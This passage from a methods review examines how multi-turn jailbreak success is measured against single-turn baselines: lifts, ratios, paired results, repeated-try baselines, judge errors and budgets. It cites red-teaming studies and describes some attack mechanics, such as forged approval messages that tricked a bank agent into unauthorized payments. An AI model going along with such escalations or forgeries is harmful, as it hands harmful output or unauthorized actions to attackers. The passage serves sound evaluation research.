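| Fails when asked plainly | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

### Four summaries of one table

The multi-turn success rate, m, is 60%, and the single-turn rate, s, is 30%. The lift, m − s, is therefore 30 percentage points, and the ratio, m/s, is 2. Of the 70 goals that the model refused when asked plainly, it complied with 35 (50%) in conversation.

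The multi-turn rate shows how often conversations of this kind end in harm, but not whether the attack had any effect. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into rarely used languages, one of their judges counted successes on 6% of the goals with Vicuna 7B. The same judge counted successes on 24% when they asked directly in English, so by this count the attack worked less well than making the request without it.

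The lift corrects for that, but it is a net figure. The 30 points are the 35 goals that only the conversation achieved minus the 5 that only the plain request achieved. The lift also can't exceed 1 − s, so a model that already answers 90% of plain requests can show a lift of at most 10 points, however vulnerable it is.

The ratio can't exceed 1/s, so it instead favours models with a high plain rate. With a plain rate of 30% the ratio can reach only 3.3, but with a plain rate of 1% it can reach 100. Models that refuse plain requests very reliably can therefore have the highest ratios. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the example, successes doubled, but failures fell only from 70 to 40, a drop of 43%.

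The success rate among goals the model refused when asked plainly can always range from 0% to 100%, and it comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that escalation "breaks" a model. But like any measure that drops the goals a model answered when asked plainly, it ignores the 5 goals that the model answered then but not in the conversation, and it is a poor basis for ranking models.

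Judge errors distort the ratio far more than the lift. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harmful replies in both tests and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If a model's true rates are 1% and 20%, the judge will report, on average, 10.8% and 26%. The lift falls from 19 points to 15, while the ratio falls from 20 to 2.4.

A judge whose error rates differ between the single-turn and multi-turn tests can produce an apparent lift where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that error rates can also vary between attack methods. For example, attacks that append nonsense characters may cause the model to give confused, rambling replies that judges mistake for successes.

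### Which goals, and not just how many

A reader can calculate the lift and the ratio from the two totals, but calculating the 50% requires paired results, which show how each goal did in both tests. Many reports publish only the totals, which are consistent with a wide range of values for that percentage.

Let a be the share of goals that succeed both ways, so that the share that succeeds only in conversation is m − a. The overlap a can't be larger than s or m, and it can't be smaller than s + m − 1, because the two groups of successes have to overlap if they add up to more than all the goals. The share that succeeds only in conversation therefore lies between

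max(0, m − s) and min(m, 1 − s)

With s = 30% and m = 60%, that is anywhere from 30% to 60% of the goals. All three columns below have a lift of 30 points and a ratio of 2:

| Goals that succeed | Greatest possible overlap | The example | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Only when asked plainly | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Only in conversation | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Neither way | 40 | 35 | 10 |
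| Success rate among refused goals | 43% | 50% | 86% |

If the overlap were as large as possible, a developer who tested only multi-turn conversations would find every failure. If there were no overlap, the model would have two separate weaknesses, and that developer would miss 30 goals that anyone could achieve by asking directly.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* compares multi-turn attacks with one-message versions of them, not with plain requests. Averaged over the models, single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn prompts 24.1%, but the format had opposite effects on different models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in multi-turn form and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt.

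Some goals will succeed in just one of two tests by chance. If a model has a 30% chance of answering any request in the set, two identical rounds of plain requests will disagree on about 42 goals in 100, with roughly 21 in each direction. The evidence that the conversation matters is therefore an imbalance between the two directions. In the example, 35 goals succeeded only in conversation and 5 only when asked plainly. If the conversation made no difference, each of those 40 goals would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split this lopsided toward the conversation would occur less than once in a million tests. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and it also requires paired results.

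### Cisco's 15 closed models

The choice between lift and ratio matters a good deal in the study of 15 closed models by Conley and Chang. These are their results for seven of the models, with differences and ratios calculated from them:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 2.6 |
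| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 0.2 |

Between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, the success rate rises by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-5.4. Cisco's blog post reports these increases as ratios, 4x for Gemini 3 Pro and 9x for GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.4 look like the model that conversation weakens more. Ratios based on the attacks each model resisted favour GPT-5.4. Its share of resisted attacks fell by 23% (from 97.26% to 75.32%), while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 67% (from 81.90% to 26.65%). For a buyer who expects persistent attackers, the multi-turn success rates are probably enough, and Gemini 3 Pro's is three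 times as high as GPT-5.4's.

GPT-5.4's ratio is also unstable because its baseline is only about 55 successful prompts. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and a slightly stronger set with 110 successes would have halved the ratio.

None of these differences is a lift in the strict sense, because a lift compares the same goals. Conley and Chang call the evaluation "paired", but they pair the results by model, giving each model both tests. They don't state that the two tests used the same goals, and they sort the single prompts by content types such as hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, but the conversations by categories such as murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. The bounds for paired results can't be applied either, since there are no common goals to pair.

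The denominators also differ (prompts in one test, attacks in the other), and a conversation could contain several attacks. About a quarter of the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. If its conversations contained similar numbers of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success could range from a quarter, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, to 100%, if they were spread out.

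Comparisons within one column avoid these problems. In the same test, Grok's multi-turn rate was 88.30% with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on, a more trustworthy contrast than any difference between columns.

The study also gives good support to the practical advice not to judge a model by a single-turn score. Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning Grok have almost identical single-turn rates, but their multi-turn rates are the lowest and the highest of the 15 models. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would have had no warning of this difference. The study can't show that the turns caused it, and Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal.

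They recommend manually reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. This rule flags eight models, including Nova 2 Lite, which is reasonable given how often single prompts succeed against it. But it misses Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. A rule that flagged fivefold increases would catch Claude Opus 4.5 but miss Gemini 3 Pro.

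Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. It argues in the post that protection has to come from outside the model, and says the findings inform capabilities like those in its Cisco AI Defense product. That is a reason to check the headline ratios against the full report, which does include the Amazon results that don't fit the general pattern.

### A large effect from one kind of attack

Even when the single-turn and multi-turn tests use the same attacks, a few attacks can account for most of the difference in success rate. Uchibeke took 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a bank's AI agent send money where its rules didn't allow, and replayed them on 14 models in a simulated bank, both as full conversations and with only the final message. A run succeeded if the money moved, so no judge was needed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the payment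 check tested in the same study, but the figures here come from runs without that check.

At the three contest levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the successes were:

| Attack category | Final message alone | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
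| All others | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

Overall, the full conversations succeeded about 14 times as often as the final messages, although the difference is only a third of a percentage point. In the JSON injection category, the ratio is 112. Without that category, the overall ratio falls to about 2, based on only 18 successes for the full conversations and 9 for the final messages.

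Almost all the successes in that category came from 103 attempts in eight contest sessions, where the attacker forged a message to make it look as if the agent's own recipient check had already approved the payee. These attacks account for 111 of the 130 successful conversations and worked on seven of the 14 models. Uchibeke concludes that a few similar attacks can produce an overall multi-turn effect, and recommends reporting results by technique.

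The last-message control may also exaggerate the effect of these attempts. Uchibeke reports 1,441 full conversations for them but only 532 final-message runs (38 attempts on 14 models). In the other 65 attempts, the forgery was probably in an earlier message, which the control leaves out. Part of the hundredfold effect may therefore come from removing the forgery rather than the conversation around it. Still, only one of the 532 runs succeeded, so the earlier messages seem to have mattered even when the forgery came last.

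At the contest's top level, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions told it to call the payment tool anyway and promised that a guard would intercept the call. Roughly a third of all the full conversations at this level led to a payment, compared with about a sixth of the final messages. But of the 3,408 full conversations that led to a payment with no guard in place, 51.6% did so on the first turn, before the attacker had sent a second message. Uchibeke attributes the high rate to the instructions and excludes this level from the headline results.

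### Keeping what succeeded

A comparison is biased if the tester keeps goals or conversations because of how they did in one of the tests. The 100 goals from the start of this section give very different results depending on which ones the tester keeps:

| Goals kept | Plain rate | Multi-turn rate | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| The 60 that succeeded in conversation | 42% | 100% | +58 |
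| The 30 that succeeded when asked plainly | 100% | 83% | −17 |
| The 70 that failed when asked plainly | 0% | 50% | +50 |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. Keeping only the goals where the conversation succeeded nearly doubles the lift, while keeping only those where the plain request succeeded makes the conversation look counterproductive. The tester can legitimately report the 50% in the last row as a rate among refused goals, but it overstates the lift for the whole set by 20 points.

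Rerunning the kept conversations removes only part of the bias. Those that succeeded by luck will often fail the second time, so the 100% success rate will drop. But the set will still contain goals and wordings that suit a conversation, an advantage the single prompts lack.

MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attacks by Song and colleagues, is a good place to look for this bias because its attacks were selected for success. Language models wrote conversations of two to six turns for a large pool of harmful intents. The team tried each conversation on four open models and kept it only if at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge counted it as a success and it stayed close to the original intent. Borderline conversations were rewritten and tested again. The team then retrained the attack-writing models on the successes and repeated the process.

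The single-prompt attacks in their comparison came from a different generator, and Song and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for them. The conversations had therefore been screened for effectiveness, while the single prompts apparently had not.

The largest reported gap, 44.8 points, comes from a chart comparing single prompts with six-turn conversations in the five categories of harm where single prompts succeeded least often. Categories picked for a low baseline will tend to show a large gain, partly because some of the low rates are due to chance.

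The judges add to the problem. Song and colleagues used LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini both to select the conversations and to score the finished collection. If a judge tends to misclassify a certain kind of harmless reply as harmful, the filter will keep conversations that produce such replies, and the same judge will count them as successes again. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about attacks that choose the best of many responses. In a comparison with human labels, LLaMA Guard wrongly flagged 60.0% of the harmless replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That model's success rate on MultiBreak was 83.3% with LLaMA Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

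An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to a test without selection. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests, unlike those in the collection, and had their trained models turn them into conversations. They don't describe any filtering for success at this stage.

| Target model | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
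| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations still succeed more often on all three models, but by 2.8, 12.8 and 6.8 points for two to six turns, far less than 44.8. Longer conversations don't consistently do better. Using the original request as the baseline, rather than a purpose-built attack, should, if anything, have made the conversations look better.

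Selection may not explain the whole contrast. The new requests may have been harder to turn into conversations, and 8.0% of only 50 requests is four successes. But on the finished collection, success rates for these three models were 68% to 83% under LLaMA Guard and 27% to 63% under GPT-4o-mini. Unfiltered conversations from the same kind of generator had much lower success rates, so filtering probably accounts for a good part of the collection's strength. Filtering is fine for a collection meant to stress-test models, but it makes the collection a poor source for estimating how much the extra turns contribute.

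Testers can also accidentally select on success when they sort finished conversations by length. In *PsychoPass* (2026), a program ran 7,525 gradual escalations against four models, stopping each one at success or after eight turns. The successes, 69.6% of the total, took 3.3 turns on average, and every failure lasted the full eight. A chart of success by length would make longer conversations look safer, but the stopping rule alone could produce that pattern. To avoid this, testers can plot the share of all goals achieved by each turn, which keeps every conversation in the denominator.

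## Giving the single prompt as many tries as the conversation

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five replies, while a plain request sent once gives one. If the judge scores every reply and each has the same small chance of being harmful, the conversation will succeed more often even if escalation has no effect on the model. A repeated-request baseline corrects for this by sending the plain request as many times as the attack's budget allows. The correction can be large, depending on what counts as a try.

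### From one try to many

Suppose a request succeeds with probability p each time someone sends it in a fresh conversation. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

The any-of-K rate is the share of goals with at least one success in K tries. If each try has a 5% chance of success on every goal, ten tries will succeed on about 40% of the goals, even though the model is no more likely to comply on the tenth try than on the first.

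In practice p differs between goals, and the one-try rate is only its average. All three test sets below have a one-try rate of 5%:

| Goals | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| Half have p = 10%, half have p = 0 | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 in 100 always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top row is the highest possible rate, because extra tries don't help with goals that have already succeeded or never will. A tester who knows only the one-try rate can therefore conclude only that the any-of-K rate lies between that rate and the formula's result, which is often a very wide range.

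Real models are far from the top row. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to each of four small open models, repeating each request 20 times at a mix of temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same verdict all 20 times, and 5.9% of all replies complied. If every request had had a 5.9% chance, about 70% of them would have succeeded at least once in 20 tries. The actual share was at most 38%, even if every request with mixed verdicts got at least one compliant reply.

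A much stronger model shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have passed 98% by the 20th.

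Testers can avoid the uniform formula if they log the result of every try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an estimator from research on code-writing models. If c of n logged replies to a request succeeded, the chance that a random K of them include a success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

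where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 20 replies, the any-of-5 estimate is 45%. Averaging these estimates over the goals gives the any-of-K rate without assuming that the goals are alike.

This works only up to the number of replies in the log. For more tries than that, estimating p for each goal and putting it into the formula gives a rate that is too low. A goal with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, although its true chance may be 1 in 500. When Feng and colleagues used 100 tries to predict success rates at 1,000, this method was off by 12 percentage points on average. Fitting a curve to the spread of p across goals reduced the error to 1.7 points.

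They also found that the better of two single-prompt attacks can depend on K, the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the higher success rate with one try, but the other had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the first attack's success rate was 75% and the second's was 93%.

The any-of-K rate suits a developer who worries that one harmful reply is enough to do damage. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if all K tries succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. An attack with p = 90% on every goal has an any-of-ten rate of almost 100% but an all-of-ten rate of 35%, so readers need to know which rate a report uses as well as the number of tries.

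### From 35% to 86%

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reported a success rate of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% for attacks of up to five turns. Having five chances could explain the whole 51-point gap. If every single-turn try independently had a 35% chance of success, whatever the request, at least one of five tries would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time, slightly more often than the conversations did.

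The conversation may still have added something, because 88% is the most that five tries could achieve. If half the goals had a 70% chance of success on each try and the other half had none, the one-try rate would still be 35%, but five tries would achieve only 50% of the goals. The conversations would then beat five single-prompt tries by 36 points, and the two published rates are consistent with either that gain or no gain.

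The calculation also treats a later turn as a fresh try. After a refusal, the model's next input includes that refusal, which could make it more likely to refuse again. If so, an attacker would need some skill to match what five fresh conversations would achieve. To find out, a tester would have to run the single-turn attack five times on each goal and compare the results with those of the multi-turn attack.

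A run stops at its first success, so five turns is a maximum here. The repeated baseline should stop the same way if the tester wants to compare the average number of messages as well as the success rate. If every attempt has a 35% chance of success, an attacker who stops at the first success sends an average of about 2.5 messages per goal.

### Asking again without an attack

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries and the other had one. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established attack. Their method drew eight replies to each request under each of 49 generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The established attack took 500 steps to improve its prompt but got only one reply to the final version. If each reply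 had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count the established attack as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts worked.

They then repeated part of the experiment, this time drawing 49 replies under each setting. The one-try rate stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance on each try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success over 49 tries, so the any-of-49 rate rose even though the average reply was no more harmful.

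Chouldechova and colleagues got their most striking result without using an attack. Chu and colleagues had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat fulfilled 31% of their 160 requests, many of which break no rule, when asked once. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each request at a temperature of 2.0, the model fulfilled 83% of the requests at least once. The best attack in Chu's comparison scored 88% on this model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because the two teams used different judges, although they expect the judges to agree in most cases.

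A temperature of 2.0 is also far from normal use, and someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't set it. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of their 50 plain requests, they used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. These are the shares of requests with at least one success, next to the results for a single reply:

| Judge | 1 reply | 100 replies |
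|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | not done | about 42% |

All three judges gave the model a perfect score on a single reply. But by the table's lowest estimate, someone who only repeated the prompt would have achieved two goals in five. The manual figure is based on one author's subjective judgement, so it is only a rough check, but it agrees fairly well with the StrongREJECT judge.

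Llama 2 dates from 2023, and repeating a prompt seems to be much less effective against current services. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four flagship models, the rate of at least one success in ten tries ranged from 0% to 4.2%. When the baseline is that low, the number of tries explains very little of a high success rate in conversation, but a tester has to run the baseline to know this.

### Judge errors add up too

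More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If every reply is harmless but the judge wrongly flags 2% of them, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of goals after ten replies and 87% after 100. As with successes, this share grows more slowly if the errors cluster on a few goals.

A judge's error rate can be too small to notice in an ordinary check and still matter over 100 replies. A judge that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless replies would have about a 70% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of 50, but it would produce an apparent success rate of 50% over 100 replies per goal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many replies.

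Repeated tries can get different verdicts even when the replies are identical. Larsen looked at requests for which a model had given exactly the same reply five times at temperature zero. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave mixed verdicts on the five identical replies in 9 of 154 cases, so some of the variation from resampling that model comes from the judge.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), annotators read 6,642 replies from four open models that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. They counted a reply as harmful even if it complied only partially or gave incorrect information. The replies came from five methods, one of which draws up to 10,000 replies per goal. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of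 its flags that were correct.

That correction is crude because multiplying by the share of correct flags can take off too much. If a goal has 20 flagged replies, at least one may well be harmful even if most are not. The paper's better practical advice is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges was less useful because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some goals.

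If both tests produce the same number of replies, the judge has the same number of chances to make a mistake in each, but its error rates may still differ between single replies and conversations.

### Five attacks under two budgets

Budgets and judges also distort comparisons between multi-turn attacks. For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on the same 159 goals under two budgets. The large budget followed each attack's original design, with up to 50 interactions. The small one allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They scored the results once with the attack's own judge and once by requiring three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

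| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rises from fourth in the left-hand column to first in the right-hand one, while Foot-in-the-Door drops from third to last. The budget matters most for ActorBreaker, which loses more than half its successes, and the judge matters most for Foot-in-the-Door. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack has the highest rate of the five, 81.1%, but falls to 11.3% when both controls apply. X-Teaming then has the highest rate, 25.2%.

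Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rises by five percentage points when its budget shrinks. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attack, so the increase is probably due to chance or a side effect of the changed settings. Five points is eight goals out of 159, and other differences of this size in the table could have the same causes.

Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, and it may be unfair to attacks that use lenient judges of their own. In these attacks, the judge's verdict determines the next step. If a lenient judge reports success too early, the attack stops, when it might have continued and succeeded with a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues note more generally that stopping on a judge's signal changes which replies a second judge later evaluates.

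They found their own reversal on Vicuna 7B. With one reply per goal, an attack based on a story template achieved 32% of the goals, while a rewriting attack with up to 25 replies achieved 64%. When both had at most five replies, the template attack achieved 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

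The MT-JailBench results are strong evidence that a multi-turn success rate partly measures how much the attacker searched. But all five attacks in the benchmark are conversations, so the results don't show how well a single prompt would have done with the same ten or 50 interactions.

### Turns are not independent tries

In the detective-novel example, the first four messages couldn't have produced the murderer's name because none of them asked for it. On this view, the conversation contains only one real attempt, so giving the plain request five tries overcorrects.

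The objection is right about the formula. For a given goal, the chance that a conversation succeeds within T turns is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

where hₜ is the chance of success at turn t if all the earlier turns failed. When someone repeats a plain request in fresh conversations, h is the same every time. In an escalation it might be zero for three turns, 10% at the fourth and 40% at the fifth, which gives 46% overall. No single value of p describes that conversation, so putting a first-turn rate into the any-of-K formula can't show what the later turns did.

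But the objection doesn't rule out the baseline itself, because a tester who actually sends the plain request five times doesn't have to assume anything about the turns of a conversation. The baseline shows what an attacker could have achieved by using all five messages to repeat the plain request. If that works as well as leading up to the question, the four preparatory messages gave the attacker no advantage over repetition, whether or not they count as attempts.

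The turn-by-turn results can also help separate escalation from repetition. When plain requests are repeated over a whole test set, each try tends to achieve a smaller share of the remaining goals, because the easiest goals succeed early and drop out. In the test set where half the goals have p = 10%, the first try achieves 5% of the goals, but the tenth achieves only 2.8% of those still left. So if a later turn of a conversation achieves a larger share of the remaining goals than the plain request achieves on its first try, repetition alone can't be the reason. The cause could still be the wording of that message rather than the conversation before it.

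### Messages, replies, conversations or tokens

Testers who agree that budgets should be equal still have to decide what counts as one attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) counts a whole conversation as one attempt and scores only its last reply, so that single-turn and multi-turn attacks get one attempt each. It also defines a second rate that counts every turn as an attempt, and gives that rate a separate symbol because the turns aren't independent.

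*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) matches methods by the number of calls to the target model. The multi-turn attacks get one conversation of up to five turns, and the researchers adjusted the single-turn methods to make roughly as many calls. One of these methods reads the target's replies and revises its prompt up to five times, but the target never sees the earlier attempts. This baseline is more demanding than repeating a fixed request, because the attacker can learn from refusals. If a conversation still does better, it is less likely that the attacker's learning explains the difference and more likely that the conversation history does.

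Matching by tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, favours the single prompt. The model processes the whole history again at each turn, so a long conversation uses many more tokens than the same number of separate requests. Suppose each message has 100 tokens and each reply has 300. Five separate requests use 2,000 tokens, but a five-turn conversation uses 6,000, enough for 15 separate requests. Some services reduce this processing by storing the history between turns. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study of attacks by one AI agent on another, a single-turn attacker with a larger token budget peaked at 73.1% success in training, compared with 77.4% for one allowed up to three turns.

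The choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose a conversation of five visible turns, plus three refused messages that the tester's software deleted, achieves 40% of the goals, and that every goal has a 5% chance when asked plainly:

| Unit | Tries for the plain request | Any-of-K rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 5% |
| Turns in the finished transcript | 5 | 23% |
| All replies, including deleted ones | 8 | 34% |
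| Tokens | at least 15 | at least 54% |

The conversation looks eight times as effective as the plain request in the top row but less effective in the bottom row. Counting only the turns in the finished transcript is the hardest choice to defend, because it leaves out three replies that the attacker used.

None of the other units suits every purpose. For a person typing into a chat window, the number of messages is probably the best measure of effort. For an automated attack, computation may matter more, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of replies don't mean equal computation, since some attacks also run a second model to write or rate their prompts. Detection can also limit the number of tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. An attacker who sends the same blunt request 50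 times may be suspended before finishing, so a budget of 50 tries can overstate what repetition would achieve against a monitored service.

### Claims that need a matched budget

A tester can report that a model complied in 40% of conversations of up to five turns without a single-turn baseline, as long as the report states the budget, including retries and restarts. Ranking several models under the same attack doesn't require a baseline either, provided that every model is tested with the same budget and the judge is about equally accurate on each.

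The claim that single-turn tests miss failures also holds without a matched budget. If one plain request doesn't elicit the harm and a five-turn conversation does, the single-turn test missed a failure, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the reason. If repeating the plain request ten times would have found the same failure, the developer can sample more replies to it, which takes less effort than simulating conversations.

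Testers need a matched budget to support a claim that escalation works better than asking again, or that one attack is stronger than another. They should run both methods on the same goals, with the same settings, judge and number of tries. A comparison at only one budget may still mislead, because rankings can change with the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, so readers can compare the methods at whatever budget they think a real attacker would have.

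## Whether the conversation adds anything to its content

Even with equal numbers of tries, an escalation contains more material than a repeated plain request. A user who leads up to the ending of the detective novel mentions the house, the guests and the night of the murder, while one who repeats the plain request mentions only the murderer. If the escalation succeeds more often, the reason could be the extra material or its delivery over five turns. To find out which, a tester has to keep the content the same and change only how it is delivered.

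### Four ways to change the delivery

A tester can put the whole conversation into one message, send only the last message, remove only the early turns, or send each message in a separate conversation.

| Control | If the harm still appears | If the harm disappears |
|---|---|---|
| One-message version | The content is enough without separate turns | The turns may matter, or the packed message may confuse the model or look suspicious |
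| Last-message control | The last message works alone, as a single-prompt attack | The last message depends on the history, perhaps only for its meaning |
| Early turns removed | The later messages work without the earlier ones | The later messages depend on at least one of the earlier ones |
| Each message in a fresh conversation | The harm doesn't depend on any shared history | At least one message depends on an earlier message or reply |

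A single-turn baseline is easier to interpret when it succeeds than when it fails, because it may fail simply because the message lacks context. For example, "Who does that leave?" fails on its own because the assistant doesn't know which novel the user means.

Tannenbaum's experiment with ordinary conversations suggests how often missing information is the explanation. Tannenbaum sent the last message both alone and with a summary of the earlier turns, at most 160 words long, written by a model that had not seen the last message. Adding the summary reduced the share of answers that differed materially from those in the full conversation from 44.7% to 30.8%. The gap in how well the answers satisfied the request fell from 0.49 to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 4. A short summary could replace much of what the history had contributed. The remaining 30.8% may partly be due to chance, since each answer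 was sampled only once and answers to identical input can also differ.

Editing the history avoids the problem of missing information. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, tested whether assistants notice hazards during everyday tasks. In 60 cases, they changed one earlier user message and kept the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 in the other. The four models told the user to go ahead in 3% to 17% of trials when the hazard was present, and 71% to 85% when the edit had removed it. The final request makes sense in both versions and only the earlier message differs, so the models must have been using that message. A control using only the last message would be useless here, because nobody could say whether "go ahead" was the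 right answer without knowing the height of the vehicle.

Researchers can test whether earlier messages affect a model's responses by sending each message in its own conversation. Liu and colleagues used this control in a study of suicide risk, cited by Peart and colleagues. They gave three assistants the same user messages separately, combined into one prompt, and as a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of responses to the separate messages, 87.5% of responses to the combined prompt, and 50.0% of responses in the conversation. The conversation history therefore seems to have helped the assistants a little, but they recognized the risk far more often when they received all the messages at once.

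For an attack, the tester also has to decide whether the judge should read replies from separate conversations individually or together. Five replies may each contain a harmless fifth of something dangerous, and a judge that reads them individually will find no harm. If the replies are harmful together, the developer can't solve the problem by monitoring each conversation more closely, because the user can get each part in a separate conversation.

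### The same content in two forms

In 2024, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same attacks. The researchers disguised harmful requests so that the model had to decode them, then sent each prompt both whole and as a series of short messages. Average success rates were similar, but some attacks worked in only one version.

The experiment used only 382 attacks, split across eight models, and the researchers ran each prompt once. The Claude 3 Opus result, 41.7% against 8.3%, would fit 12 successful attacks, of which 5 worked only as conversations and 1 only as a single prompt. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would still occur about one time in five.

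Some attacks also failed because the model did not understand them. GPT-3.5 understood only 25.0% of the single prompts and 16.7% of the conversations, so the lower success rate of conversational attacks against it is weak evidence of caution. When a model understood both forms of an attack but only one form succeeded, it was usually the conversation. The researchers suggest that multi-turn attacks may become more effective as models get better at following them.

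Current models still lose track of content that arrives in pieces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message stated the whole task, and 55.4% when the same information arrived over several turns. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 94% to 42% on database tasks, but only from 97% to 88% on programming. If the goal is harmful, a model that loses track may give a useless answer without refusing, and the conversation will then look safer than the one-message version. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts to help.

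Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *M2S* that one-message versions of multi-turn attacks can match the originals or beat them by up to 17.5 percentage points.

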